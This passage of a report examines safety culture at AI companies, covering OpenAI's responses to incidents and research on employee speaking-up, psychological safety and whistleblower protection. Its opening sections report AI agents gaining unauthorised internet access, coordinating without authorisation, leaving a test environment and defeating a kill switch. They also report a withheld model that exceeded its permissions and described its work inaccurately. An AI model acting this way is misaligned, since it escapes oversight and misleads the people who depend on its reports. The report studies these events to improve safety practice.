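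Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a change in the company's thinking, but he left because he found this next to impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Speaking up can feel futile in this way when people may be willing to listen but never have the time. Press accounts of his essay include no example of managers rejecting a specific warning from him, so the essay is better evidence of how the culture felt to an experienced insider than of how OpenAI handled any one concern.

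### New rules for stopping a test

By mid-August, OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks (Fortune, 2026). Its 26 August plan also changed how staff should respond to warnings, although parts of the plan were still in development. The table lists the changes beside the failures they address.

| What happened | Where the concern stalled | What OpenAI changed or planned |
|---|---|---|
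| Late May: a team saw forbidden internet access and agents' messages | Judging it serious, or telling the right people | A list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents |
| 27 June: on-call staff let a test continue | Judging it serious, or action | For the most severe alerts, responders pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
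| 5 to 7 July: responders repaired a system and testing resumed | Reaching the leaders, and action | Clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can approve a restart |
| 8 to 19 July: nobody saw agents leave the test environment | Noticing | Compulsory monitoring of reasoning when more capable models use tools in training or tests |
| Employees' emails about weak monitoring | Action | The same compulsory monitoring, but no new way to challenge an executive's decision |

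The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change for the people on call. Anyone who wants to continue a test now needs evidence that the alert is false, whereas in June the person who wanted to stop it needed a reason. A junior responder can cite the rule to pause an expensive run, without having to claim that a disaster is coming.

The plan does much less for an employee who thinks a decision is wrong. Its escalation procedure covers misbehaviour that a monitor or an employee detects in a model. The two employees who emailed executives were objecting to how the company ran its tests and had not detected any misbehaviour. The outcome of a similar objection today would still depend on how an executive chose to respond.

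The new arrangements had an early test on 20 September, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. The September response was faster, but still well beyond 30 minutes if the alert was of the most severe kind.

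The delay does not necessarily mean that people hesitated. Robinson's essay mentions a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, and if this was the same incident, staff may have tried to stop the run sooner. The company's wider response was stronger than in July, when it resumed testing two days after finding the compromise. This time it halted training, testing and tool use by its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. A later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that the monitoring had missed.

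### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The Times attributed the decision to security concerns that the company's researchers had raised. In tests, the safety team had found that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and described its own work inaccurately.

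Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model, Astra, "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off in which a model that persists when a task gets difficult is also more likely to go beyond what the user allowed. Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, so withholding it meant giving up that improvement as well as a release date.

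This time researchers spoke up and the company pushed back its schedule. They had some advantages over the two employees who sent the emails. Their job was to find faults in the model, so they could report them without accusing anyone. They also had test results, while the two employees had an argument about what might go wrong. Finally, their findings were directly relevant to a release decision that someone had to make.

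OpenAI was also under more outside pressure by then. Attorneys general from 15 states had asked it to preserve evidence about the July incident, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it, and executives from the leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. It is therefore unclear from the decision whether the same findings would have stopped a launch in the spring.

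Jain's statement was a sign to other staff that a safety finding could stop a product, and it gave the reason publicly. An engineer with doubts about the next model could reasonably have felt more hopeful about raising them. Three days later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who had worked on METR's inquiry, along with Balesni and Wang.

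## Experiments on speaking up, leaders' responses and protection

Everyone at OpenAI experienced both the withheld launch and the dismissals three days later, so nobody can tell how much either changed what the remaining engineers were willing to report. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different conditions, but researchers have mostly run them on students, doctors and staff in other industries. How well a result applies to AI companies depends on the details of the experiment's design.

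### What people predict and what they do

In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) invited students at VU University in Amsterdam to a laboratory one at a time. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described an experiment in Rome in which six people had spent time unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had ignored two who asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat it with students, and asked the participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading those fellow students to take part. The message could not mention the risks, and had to include at least two words from a list such as "exciting" and "superb".

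The isolation experiment was made up, but the students believed it was real. The experimenter left each student alone for three minutes to think, then for seven minutes in a second room to write at a computer. The second room also had a mailbox and forms from the university's research committee, which students could use to report the study anonymously.

The researchers also described the whole situation to 138 other students, and asked what they would do and what the average student would do.

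| | Writes the message | Refuses | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for oneself | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Prediction for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| What 149 students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

Almost seven times as many students expected to report as actually did. They predicted a lower rate for other people, but it was still four times the actual rate. Nine of the 14 students who reported had already written the message, so only five both refused to write it and reported.

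Fear of retaliation explains little of this. The students could stop at any time without penalty, they could report anonymously, and the people at risk were their own friends. Many who complied said they did so because the experimenter had asked them to or because it was expected. Those who refused may not have realised they could do more. The experimenter noticed that most of them lost interest in their surroundings after refusing, so some may have ignored the forms.

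If an AI company asks its engineers whether they would report a skipped safeguard, more are therefore likely to say yes than would actually report it. Similarly, 74 percent of developers in the RIWI survey said they were willing to build a tool that restricts people's freedoms, and the true share may be higher. Questions about past behaviour avoid this error, but they miss problems that nobody recognised.

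Bocchiaro and colleagues accept that people may predict their behaviour reasonably well in familiar situations. A responder who has handled twenty alerts can probably say what she will do about the next one, but an engineer who has never contradicted a vice-president can only guess whether he would.

The 9 percent figure is a poor forecast for AI staff. Only 14 students reported, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 5 to 15 percent. The students also had ten minutes, could not consult a colleague and took orders from a stranger. Their position is closer to that of an engineer whose manager tells her to leave a bad result out of a safety report than to that of a model tester, whose employer asks her to find and report faults.

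Personality didn't help predict who would report. Students who complied, those who refused and those who reported had similar scores on six personality traits and on a measure of concern for others' interests. The researchers warn that they would have needed more than 250 participants to detect modest differences, so this is only weak evidence against trying to solve the problem by hiring braver people.

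### How a surgeon treats a trainee

The person in charge may be able to make people more likely to speak up. *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a surgeon's behavior affects how often medical students speak up when they see a surgical mistake. The 55 students trained in basic tasks on a surgery simulator, and each then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged 28 of them, chosen at random, and discouraged the other 27. The encouraged students spoke up about the mistake more often.

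A trial with groups this small will usually miss any difference below roughly 35 to 40 percentage points, so the surgeon's manner probably mattered a good deal. However, small trials that find an effect tend to exaggerate its size.

Hospital hierarchies are steeper than those in most AI teams. A medical student knows far less than the surgeon and is there to learn, while an engineer may understand her log file better than anyone above her, so her manager's tone should affect her less. But she will depend on her manager for months, whereas the students took part in only one simulated operation.

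The timing of an objection also matters. A mistake during an operation calls for an immediate objection in front of the person making it, while an engineer who notices something in a log can write a careful message the next morning, perhaps to somebody else. The trial applies better to a launch meeting, where the engineer has a minute to object before the discussion moves on.

### Asking for criticism or disclosing it

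The surgeon set a tone before anyone had raised a concern, but whether people keep speaking up may depend more on what leaders do with the criticism they get. In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Coutifaris and Grant (2022) tested this by randomly assigning some leaders of real teams to ask for feedback on their own performance, and others to tell their teams about criticism they had already received.

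A year later, leaders who disclosed criticism of themselves had raised psychological safety in their teams, while leaders who asked for criticism had not. The researchers interviewed leaders and employees two years after the experiment to find out why. Asking had worked at first, Beasley says in *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?*, a University of Notre Dame account of the research. But most leaders then became defensive about the answers or ignored them, and the openness disappeared.

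Leaders who disclosed criticism of themselves had in effect publicly promised to keep doing so. Their employees became more open about themselves in response, and the feedback that followed was easier to act on. Leaders also found it harder to ignore a fault that the whole team had heard about. Coutifaris and Grant found no damage to the leaders' reputation for competence, although managers sometimes worry that admitting faults will make them look weak.

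The same researchers had also studied chief executives who asked for feedback or disclosed it without being told to. Both behaviours went with higher psychological safety in the top management team, as rated by board members. That result alone would have made asking look like good advice. Asking may have had a different result in the experiment because an executive who asks unprompted usually wants to know, while a manager who asks because a researcher said so may not have thought about what to do with the answer.

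This experiment is the closest thing to causal evidence that it helps when leaders acknowledge criticism. Disclosing criticism shows a team that the leader received it and was willing to repeat it, but the experiment didn't separately test whether it helps to fix the problem or reply to the person who raised it. The explanation for the result also relies on interviews held long afterwards, when people may have remembered events as simpler than they were. The researchers measured psychological safety, which is a belief, and did not count the concerns people raised, so teams that felt safer may not have reported more.

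Even so, the result counts against the common habit of ending each launch meeting with "any concerns?" and doing nothing with the replies, because the effect of that approach faded. A manager might do better to begin with "Two of you told me I rushed the last review, and this is what I have changed."

### One-to-one meetings and workshops

A more recent trial suggests that small changes in a manager's routine can help. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe ran it at a global healthcare company and describe it in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (revised 2025). They encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings with their staff, and randomly varied what the managers were supposed to talk about. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety*, the trial ran for six weeks in late 2021, and the researchers were particularly interested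 in whether staff would report ethical problems and misconduct.

Meetings about employees' own psychological needs raised psychological safety. Meetings about getting tasks done helped only in teams where it was already moderate. The programme worked especially well for junior leaders and for teams with a majority of men, which are common in engineering. An AI company probably holds one-to-one meetings already, so the question is what they cover. If every conversation before a release is about the remaining work, an engineer has few easy chances to mention an odd log line. But here, too, the researchers measured how safe people felt, not whether they spoke up, and they studied a healthcare company, whose staff don't face pressure to release a model before a competitor does.

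Training people to speak up has a less encouraging record. Raemer, Kolbe, Minehart and colleagues (2015), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested a workshop on speaking up, and it did not produce the improvement they had hoped for. They ran the experiment between 2008 and 2011 at a simulation centre in Boston, as part of a compulsory course on managing crises. The participants were fully trained, practising anaesthetists, who had to deal with simulated problems that came from a surgeon, a nurse or another anaesthetist.

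These doctors were experienced and already knew why errors are dangerous, so lack of knowledge probably wasn't what held them back. A workshop also doesn't change the surgeon, the schedule or the chain of command, whereas in the trial with medical students the researchers changed how the surgeon behaved. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly, and a longer course with repeated practice might work better. But a company that responds to a missed warning with a compulsory training module has little experimental evidence that it will change how staff behave.

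### What protection does to reports and investigators

Protection from retaliation changes the behaviour of both the person who makes a report and the person who receives it. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) showed this in a laboratory game with 648 students in Hamburg.

In each of 30 rounds, the computer put students into groups of four. An employer could break a rule to gain 50 points at the expense of another group member, who could do nothing about it. An employee knew whether the employer had broken the rule and could report the employer to a prosecutor. The prosecutor knew only whether the employee had made a report, and decided whether to pay for an investigation that would reveal the truth. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee.

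Half of the employees, chosen at random, were less productive than the replacement an employer could hire. Without protection, these employees expected to be dismissed whatever they did. If reporting protected them from dismissal, they had a reason to report even when the employer had done nothing wrong.

The main comparison was between a version without protection and one in which people who made a report could not lose their jobs, with 120 students in each.

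| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| More productive employees: report real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees: report real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees: report when nothing happened | 14% | 38% |
| Less productive employees: report when nothing happened | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
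| Misconduct that nobody detected | 29% | 38% |

Without protection from dismissal, employers dismissed 30 percent of the more productive employees who reported misconduct but only 1 percent of those who kept quiet, even though replacing a productive employee cost the employer money. When employers could not dismiss employees who reported, employees reported far more of the real misconduct.

More of the misconduct nevertheless went undetected when employees were protected, because prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports. Without protection, employees reported about 70 percent of the misconduct and prosecutors investigated 93 percent of reports, so reports led to investigations of about 65 percent of the misconduct. With protection, employees reported about 92 percent, but prosecutors investigated only 65 percent of reports, so that share fell to 60 percent. If prosecutors had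 investigated reports at the same rate as without protection, only about 13 percent of the misconduct would have gone undetected.

Unfounded reports explain part of this. A prosecutor lost 20 points if an investigation found nothing, and ended up 10 points better off than if he had ignored the report if it uncovered misconduct. Investigating was therefore worthwhile only if more than two in three reports were true. Reports just cleared that threshold without protection but fell short of it with protection.

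But prosecutors also seem to have distrusted protected reports more than they deserved. In another version, employees got protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. Unfounded reports became much rarer, and 76 percent of all reports were true, a higher share than without any protection. Yet prosecutors investigated only 79 percent of reports, the same share as in a version where any investigation brought protection and 54 percent of reports were true.

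Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend protecting only people whose reports turn out to be right, because in real life proof can take years. Such a rule would be even worse for an engineer whose only evidence is one ambiguous log line, because she can't know when she reports it whether an investigation will confirm her concern.

Protection did not reduce misconduct in the main comparison either. In a later version of the experiment, employers had no financial reason to dismiss less productive staff. Protection then nearly doubled the reporting of real misconduct and slightly reduced the misconduct itself. But unfounded reports rose from about 5 percent to around half, and prosecutors again investigated fewer reports.

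An AI company should probably expect fewer deliberately false reports than this. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect the same of workplaces in general, because a false report can damage the reporter's reputation and job prospects. The Hamburg employees also had no doubt about the facts, but an engineer might in good faith report a file transfer that turns out to be a harmless permission setting. Her report would be unfounded in one sense, but her company should want her to do the same next time.

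Honest mistakes still take up an investigator's time, so they may well cause the same problem for the people who receive reports. A company can reduce this problem by making fruitless investigations less of a burden on investigators. If the prosecutors had lost 2 points instead of 20 for finding nothing, investigating would have been worthwhile even when only one report in six was true. In practice, that means having enough investigators and making sure managers do not hold an empty result against them.

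### Rewards and an audience

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in a game with no investigator. Every report automatically brought a penalty for the guilty manager, so no employee could think reporting was futile.

Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first solved puzzles together to build some loyalty. The manager could then double the firm's shared fund by breaking the law, which benefited the employees but took money from six people who played the public. Reporting the manager cost an employee the equivalent of $2.50, but in some sessions it also earned them a $5 reward. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the crime harmed them, and whether the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

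| Share of employees willing to report | Public unaware of the harm | Public aware of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no faces | 19% | 23% |
| Reward, no faces | 59% | 21% |
| Faces, no reward | 9% | 18% |
| Reward and faces | 40% | 57% |

On average, rewards added 36 percentage points when the public was unaware of the harm and 21 when it was aware. Rewards and public approval worked best together, so the researchers found no sign that payment destroys the value of approval by making whistleblowers look greedy, as critics of rewards worry. But the reward made no difference when the public knew of the harm and had no way to respond. The researchers had not predicted this and could only speculate about the reason. Each condition had between 20 and 34 employees, so some of the irregularity may be chance.

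The faces reduced reporting by about 15 points when the public didn't know it had been harmed, and raised it by about as much when the public knew. Employees presumably expected to look like informers in the first case and defenders of the public in the second. Many AI safety concerns resemble the first case, because a flaw found before release has not yet hurt anyone and outsiders may not understand it. Publicity could then discourage an engineer more than it helps her. But her colleagues' opinion probably matters more to her than the public's, and the researchers deliberately left messages from colleagues out of the game.

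Employees in this game could not report an innocent manager, so it cannot show whether rewards also attract false reports. Only about 8 percent of managers broke the law, so most employees never faced a real crime. Instead, the researchers asked every employee in advance what they would do if their manager broke the law. Unlike the Amsterdam students, who answered a similar question badly, these employees gave binding answers that could cost them money. Butler and colleagues cite a review of dozens of experiments, which found that effects measured by this method also appeared when people responded to real events. The differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the overall figure of 33 percent willing to report.

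### Small stakes and perfect protection

In the Hamburg game, an employee who lost her job lost 40 points, worth €2.67, and only if the computer later picked that round as one of the three that counted. An engineer with $1.25 million in unvested shares has several hundred thousand times as much to lose. The harm she might prevent is also far greater, but she bears the loss herself while other people receive most of the benefit. Laboratory reporting rates therefore probably overstate how often employees would report when they expect serious retaliation.

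The experiments don't show whether protection would do more or less good in an AI company than in the laboratory. The stakes are larger in a company, which makes protection more valuable. But protection in the game was perfect, because the software did not let an employer dismiss anyone who had reported. A real employer can retaliate in subtler ways that are hard to prove, so people are less willing to rely on the protection they have.

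The game also reshuffled the groups every round, so nobody could earn a reputation. In a company, an investigator learns which engineers raise concerns that turn out to matter. The investigator should therefore trust a protected report from one of those engineers more than the prosecutors trusted protected reports in the game, though this does little for a new employee, who has no track record yet.

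An AI company could test some of this itself, much as security teams send fake phishing emails to see who reports them. It could plant harmless anomalies in its test logs, randomly choose which managers first disclose criticism of themselves, and count how many anomalies reach someone who can stop a run. This would measure what engineers do in their real jobs and under their own managers. The company would have to tell staff beforehand that such drills take place, and an engineer who suspected a drill might then take a real warning less seriously.

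## Field studies of leaders, performance reviews and candour

The trials of leaders who disclosed criticism and of one-to-one meetings measured how safe people felt, not how often they reported a problem. Some field studies in hospitals, factories and restaurants come closer to measuring reporting, because they compare what staff say about their team with what other people observed. But the researchers could not assign managers to teams at random, so other differences between teams may explain some of the results.

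### Measuring psychological safety

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, wrote a seven-item questionnaire that later researchers have often adapted. People rate how accurately each statement describes their team, from 1 to 7. Four of the statements are:

- "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you."
- "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues."
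- "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help."
- "It is safe to take a risk on this team."

Agreeing with the statement about mistakes or the one about help should lower the team's score, so researchers reverse the answers to those statements, and a 2 becomes a 6. They then average each person's answers, and average those results across the team.

A team's average psychological safety score is meaningful only if teammates broadly agree. At the office furniture maker where Edmondson first used the questionnaire, differences between teams accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 3 percent for questions about their own motivation. Psychological safety was therefore partly a property of the team, but teammates still differed a good deal. If seven engineers score 6 and the eighth scores 2, their team averages 5.5, which is above the furniture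 maker's average of 5.25. Looking only at the average would miss the low score of the eighth engineer, who may be the only one who has read the log.

The statement about taking risks could also mislead an AI company. Edmondson meant social risks, such as admitting ignorance, but an engineer might think of technical ones. A team could then get a high score because it is comfortable testing models in an insecure sandbox.

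Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, measured psychological safety more narrowly, by asking individuals about speaking up. One of their three items is "It is safe for me to speak up around here." A 2024 review by Liu and colleagues judged this the most rigorous scale available but found it in only 5 of 238 samples. Two companies that both report high psychological safety may therefore have asked quite different questions.

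### Why better-led hospital units recorded more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with better leaders to have fewer drug errors. She studied eight units chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators checked patients' charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential reports from staff. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists separately rated their unit and its nurse manager.

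The units with better ratings had more recorded errors. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days, and their correlation with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings of the units matched exactly.

Edmondson's explanation was that a recorded error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more. Errors that investigators knew about only from staff reports correlated at 0.79 with the coaching ratings, compared with 0.31 for errors that also showed up in the charts. Drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to the ratings, which counts against the idea that well-led units had sicker patients.

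A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while those in punitive units tended to wear business suits. One nurse in a punitive unit said she was treated like a naughty two-year-old after making an error.

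Edmondson studied only eight units, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. She also had no way to count errors that nobody detected, so she could not show that the open units made fewer of them. Still, differences in reporting explain her results better than the idea that good managers cause mistakes.

### Reading a count of reports

A low number of reports can mean that little is going wrong or that people are keeping quiet. Suppose one AI team has 10 anomalies in a quarter and reports 8, while another has 40 and reports 4. An executive who compares the number of reports will conclude that the second team is twice as safe, although it has four times as many problems. Setting a target for fewer reports would make underreporting worse, since the easiest way to meet the target is to stop reporting. A rise in reports after a company replaces a manager may be good news, because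 it can mean that people have become more willing to speak up.

A second source of information helps tell the two apart, as the charts did in the hospitals. Suppose automatic monitors flag 50 anomalies, and staff who can't see those flags report 30. If 15 anomalies are on both lists, staff reported 30 percent of what the monitors caught. If they also reported 30 percent of everything else, there were about 100 anomalies in total. The true number is probably higher, because obvious anomalies tend to be on both lists.

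Researchers can also compare staff surveys with outcomes that don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. *The Correlation Between Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Safety* (2021) did this with ratings from 2,073 staff who care for newborns. Units with better ratings for teamwork (correlation 0.39) and safety climate (0.29) tended to have fewer infections. But the researchers compared both ratings with infection and eight other clinical measures, which gave them eighteen chances to find a link, so the weaker result could easily be luck. Such a comparison would be harder still at an AI company, because serious incidents are too rare to distinguish one team from another.

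### Teams at a furniture maker

In her 1999 study, Edmondson examined whether psychological safety is associated with behaviour that helps a team learn, such as discussing errors, asking for feedback and testing assumptions aloud. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams. She also asked managers outside each team who used its work to rate how the team behaved and performed.

Teams that felt safer reported much more of this behaviour, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation fell to 0.60 when the outside managers rated the behaviour instead. Part of the original figure may therefore come from people who like their team rating it highly on everything, but the relationship remained strong. The outside managers also rated safer teams' work more highly, and the statistical analysis suggested that these teams performed better because they learned more.

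Margie, a member of a team that stained furniture, said that under an earlier leader, when colleagues pointed out drips on a part, the team had looked for faults in those colleagues' work to get even. Now, she said, the team thanked them and fixed the drips. Someone on a publications team with low scores said the leader did not "want to know if things aren't going well".

Edmondson also measured whether members believed that their team could achieve its goals. Once she accounted for psychological safety, this belief did not predict members' ratings of their team's learning, though it still slightly predicted outside managers' ratings. This is at most weak evidence that fear silences people more than a sense of futility does, because her questions asked whether the team could do its job, and a confident team may still expect the executives above it to ignore a warning.

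### Doctors who ask nurses for their opinion

People with less status generally have more to fear from speaking up. *Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) studied whether leaders can make up for this, using survey answers from 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units. It measured "leader inclusiveness", meaning what leaders say and do to invite other people's contributions and show that they value them. For example, the survey asked whether doctors sought the opinions of other professions. The measure used only the answers of nurses and other non-doctors, because doctors might overrate their own inclusiveness.

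As predicted, doctors felt safer than nurses and respiratory therapists, and where leaders were more inclusive, staff felt safer and the gap between the professions was smaller. Staff who felt safer were also more involved in improving care. However, all the units had already joined a quality improvement programme, and fewer than half of the invited staff responded. Getting involved in improvement projects also requires less courage than telling a doctor that a treatment is wrong.

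Nembhard and Edmondson argue that inviting people to speak up does little good unless leaders respond constructively to what they say. The randomised trial in which asking for criticism had no lasting effect supports them. In an AI company, contractors and junior testers may have the most to gain from leaders who both invite concerns and respond well to them. They see a lot of model behaviour but seldom attend the meetings where managers decide on a release.

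### Open managers and the people above them

Detert and Burris surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts at a restaurant chain, and followed 223 shift managers. They compared two aspects of leadership: openness, which means showing interest in employees' ideas and being willing to act on them, and "transformational" leadership, which means inspiring people with a vision. Both were associated with more speaking up among the servers, cooks and hosts. Among the shift managers, only openness was associated with more speaking up after the researchers accounted for how much the managers had spoken up earlier.

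The effects in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* were small, accounting for 6 percent of the differences in how much the restaurant staff spoke up, and 2 percent among the shift managers after allowing for earlier behaviour. Detert and Burris suspected that a manager's openness matters more in jobs that are harder to leave than restaurant work, where an unhappy worker can find a similar job nearby. Unvested equity makes leaving expensive for AI staff, so a manager's openness could matter more to them, although nobody has tested this.

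The link between leadership and speaking up was also stronger for shift managers with good performance ratings. An open manager may therefore hear more from high performers than from struggling employees, who may see the same problems but have less standing to raise them.

An engineer deciding whether to speak up considers senior leaders as well as her own manager. Detert and Treviño (2010), in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, interviewed 89 people in the manufacturing and research units of a large technology company. Interviewees explaining why speaking up seemed risky or pointless mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss.

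Employees' worries also depended on how senior the leader was. With immediate bosses, they mentioned futility almost twice as often as fear, usually because the boss lacked the power to act. With more senior leaders, they mentioned fear more often, and those who expected no result thought the leader wasn't interested. Much of this fear was habitual deference to authority and had little to do with anything the leader had done, so people may fear even a friendly vice-president.

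In research units, division heads mattered most to people's willingness to speak up, because they could settle the unit's main uncertainties. A concern can go no further if an employee's manager is kind but has no power over the release date, and nobody dares to contact the vice-president. An AI company that trains only its front-line managers to listen may miss the leaders whose reactions matter.

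Detert and Treviño also found that hotlines, open-door policies and ombudspersons can make people more nervous, because their existence suggests that ordinary conversation isn't safe. One interviewee asked who paid the ombudsman's salary. The finding is a reason to doubt that a hotline is enough, but it doesn't show that people would report more without one. Companies also arrange meetings between staff and their manager's manager. There is little research on these meetings, according to *Being Bypassed*, a study of technology managers whose staff attend them.

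### What people keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, also asked their forty interviewees, all working MBA students, what they had kept quiet about. Fifteen mentioned the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, the most common subject. Fourteen had withheld concerns about how the organisation worked, nine a disagreement with a policy or decision, and eight an ethical or fairness issue.

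Several people could talk to their boss about a particular task or project but not about wider problems in the organisation. An engineer might readily report a sandbox fault but say nothing about a manager who keeps approving tests without checking the sandbox.

The researchers also counted the reasons people gave:

| Reason for silence | People who gave it, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Being seen as a troublemaker or complainer | 12 |
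| Damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 8 |

The order means very little, because each reason was given by only one more person than the next, and many people gave several reasons. But a law against retaliation does little to address the top two reasons, which are easy to overlook in a debate about dismissals and equity.

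Milliken and colleagues explain how being labelled a troublemaker can do an employee lasting damage. Her coworkers take even innocent questions as attacks. They trust her less and leave her out of discussions, so she gets less information and help. Her work then suffers, and her next poor review may be accurate. By then, even a fair manager might see no connection between her poor work and the concern she raised. The interviews show that people fear this sequence but don't show how often it happens.

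Of the 34 people who had kept quiet about something, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. They may have been wrong about what their colleagues were thinking. If they were right, several people could have raised most of these concerns, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

### How managers rate people who object

Burris tested whether the fear of a worse review is justified. UT News' *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) reported, based on his early experiments, that employees who fear repercussions are not just paranoid. His published paper, *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), distinguished challenging voice, which tries to change an accepted policy or practice, from supportive voice, which defends one.

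The Institute for Public Relations' *Topic: Upward Communication* summarises his three studies. In a field study of 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, people who challenged existing practice got worse performance ratings, and people who supported it got better ones. This alone doesn't show bias, because poor performers may have more to complain about or may annoy their boss in other ways.

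Burris therefore ran two experiments. In one, 45 business students and working professionals played a manager and read material from an employee who either challenged or supported current practice. They rated challengers as less loyal, more threatening and worse performers than supporters, and were less willing to adopt their ideas. In the other, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a bookshop chain's new music department. Leaders again gave lower ratings to people who challenged them.

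The experiments make it more likely that the objection itself lowers the rating, because a manager's long experience of an employee could not have influenced the result of the reading exercise. This also limits the exercise, since a manager who has watched an engineer be right five times may welcome her sixth objection. Burris's results are some evidence against Morrison and Milliken's theory that staff exaggerate the dangers of speaking up, though staff could be right that there is a penalty and still overestimate it.

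Researchers also distinguish suggestions for improvement (promotive voice) from warnings of harm (prohibitive voice). MacMillan et al. (2020) cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Chamberlin and colleagues among the evidence that this distinction helps explain why people speak up and what happens to them afterwards. Someone who says that a model is unsafe to release is asking a manager to accept a delay to prevent a loss, whereas a proposal for a better test offers a gain. A company that praises its staff for their many ideas may therefore still hear few warnings.

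An engineer who says "our own rules require this test before release" is defending existing policy, so Burris's results suggest that her manager may resent it less than a demand for a new rule. This would be an advantage of detailed safety commitments beyond any accidents they prevent. But she is also challenging the release date, and her manager may care more about that.

### When reviews reward shipping

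Bonuses and promotions that depend on releasing products could penalise staff who raise concerns, even if no manager resents them for it. AI companies have not published data on how they rate these staff, so this is an inference from how such incentives work and from research in other industries.

An engineer might spend three weeks of a 26-week review period finding out why a model left its sandbox. If her review counts finished work, she will have about 12 percent less to show than a colleague who ignored the incident. Her manager may admire the investigation and still write that she missed her goals. If it also delays the launch into the next quarter, her manager and teammates may lose part of their bonuses, and she will know that she caused the loss.

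The benefits of a warning are also hard to see in a performance review because nobody can prove that a failure would have happened without the warning. The same is true of pausing a test.

Promotions also have a slower effect. If people who ship quickly are promoted faster, they will eventually run the teams and judge newer engineers by what worked for them. AI workers have testified that companies celebrate builders more than people who urge caution, which fits this account but doesn't show how the companies decide on bonuses. A company could also cancel the effect by rewarding safety work well enough.

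A company could track people's performance ratings before and after they first escalate a concern, and compare them with the ratings of colleagues who started at a similar level. A larger fall among those who escalated would not prove that managers were retaliating, but it would show other staff what to expect if they did the same.

### Software teams

Software work is closer to AI work than hospital or restaurant work is, and there is now a lot of research on software teams. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026. Psychological safety was mostly associated with higher productivity, better software, more innovation, greater satisfaction, and better communication and decisions. Recurring obstacles included poor communication, leadership problems, workload and a lack of resources.

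This was a mapping study, which sorts existing research by subject and, unlike a meta-analysis, does not calculate an average effect. A long list of positive associations can therefore include many from weak studies. Manzoor and colleagues looked for four kinds of performance, none of which was reporting a danger or stopping a release. A team may write better code because people ask for help freely, but still stay silent when someone has to tell a director that the product isn't ready.

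Manzoor and colleagues found many suggestions for making software teams feel safer, but little evidence on whether these suggestions work or last. Software companies therefore have few proven programmes to copy.

### Cause and effect

Most of this research would have found much the same results if speaking up created psychological safety rather than the reverse. When someone admits an error and nobody punishes them, the team learns that admitting errors is safe. Edmondson expected each to influence the other, but she surveyed the furniture teams only once, so she could not separate the two effects. Success could also lead to psychological safety, since people on a team that is doing well may find it easier to be generous about mistakes.

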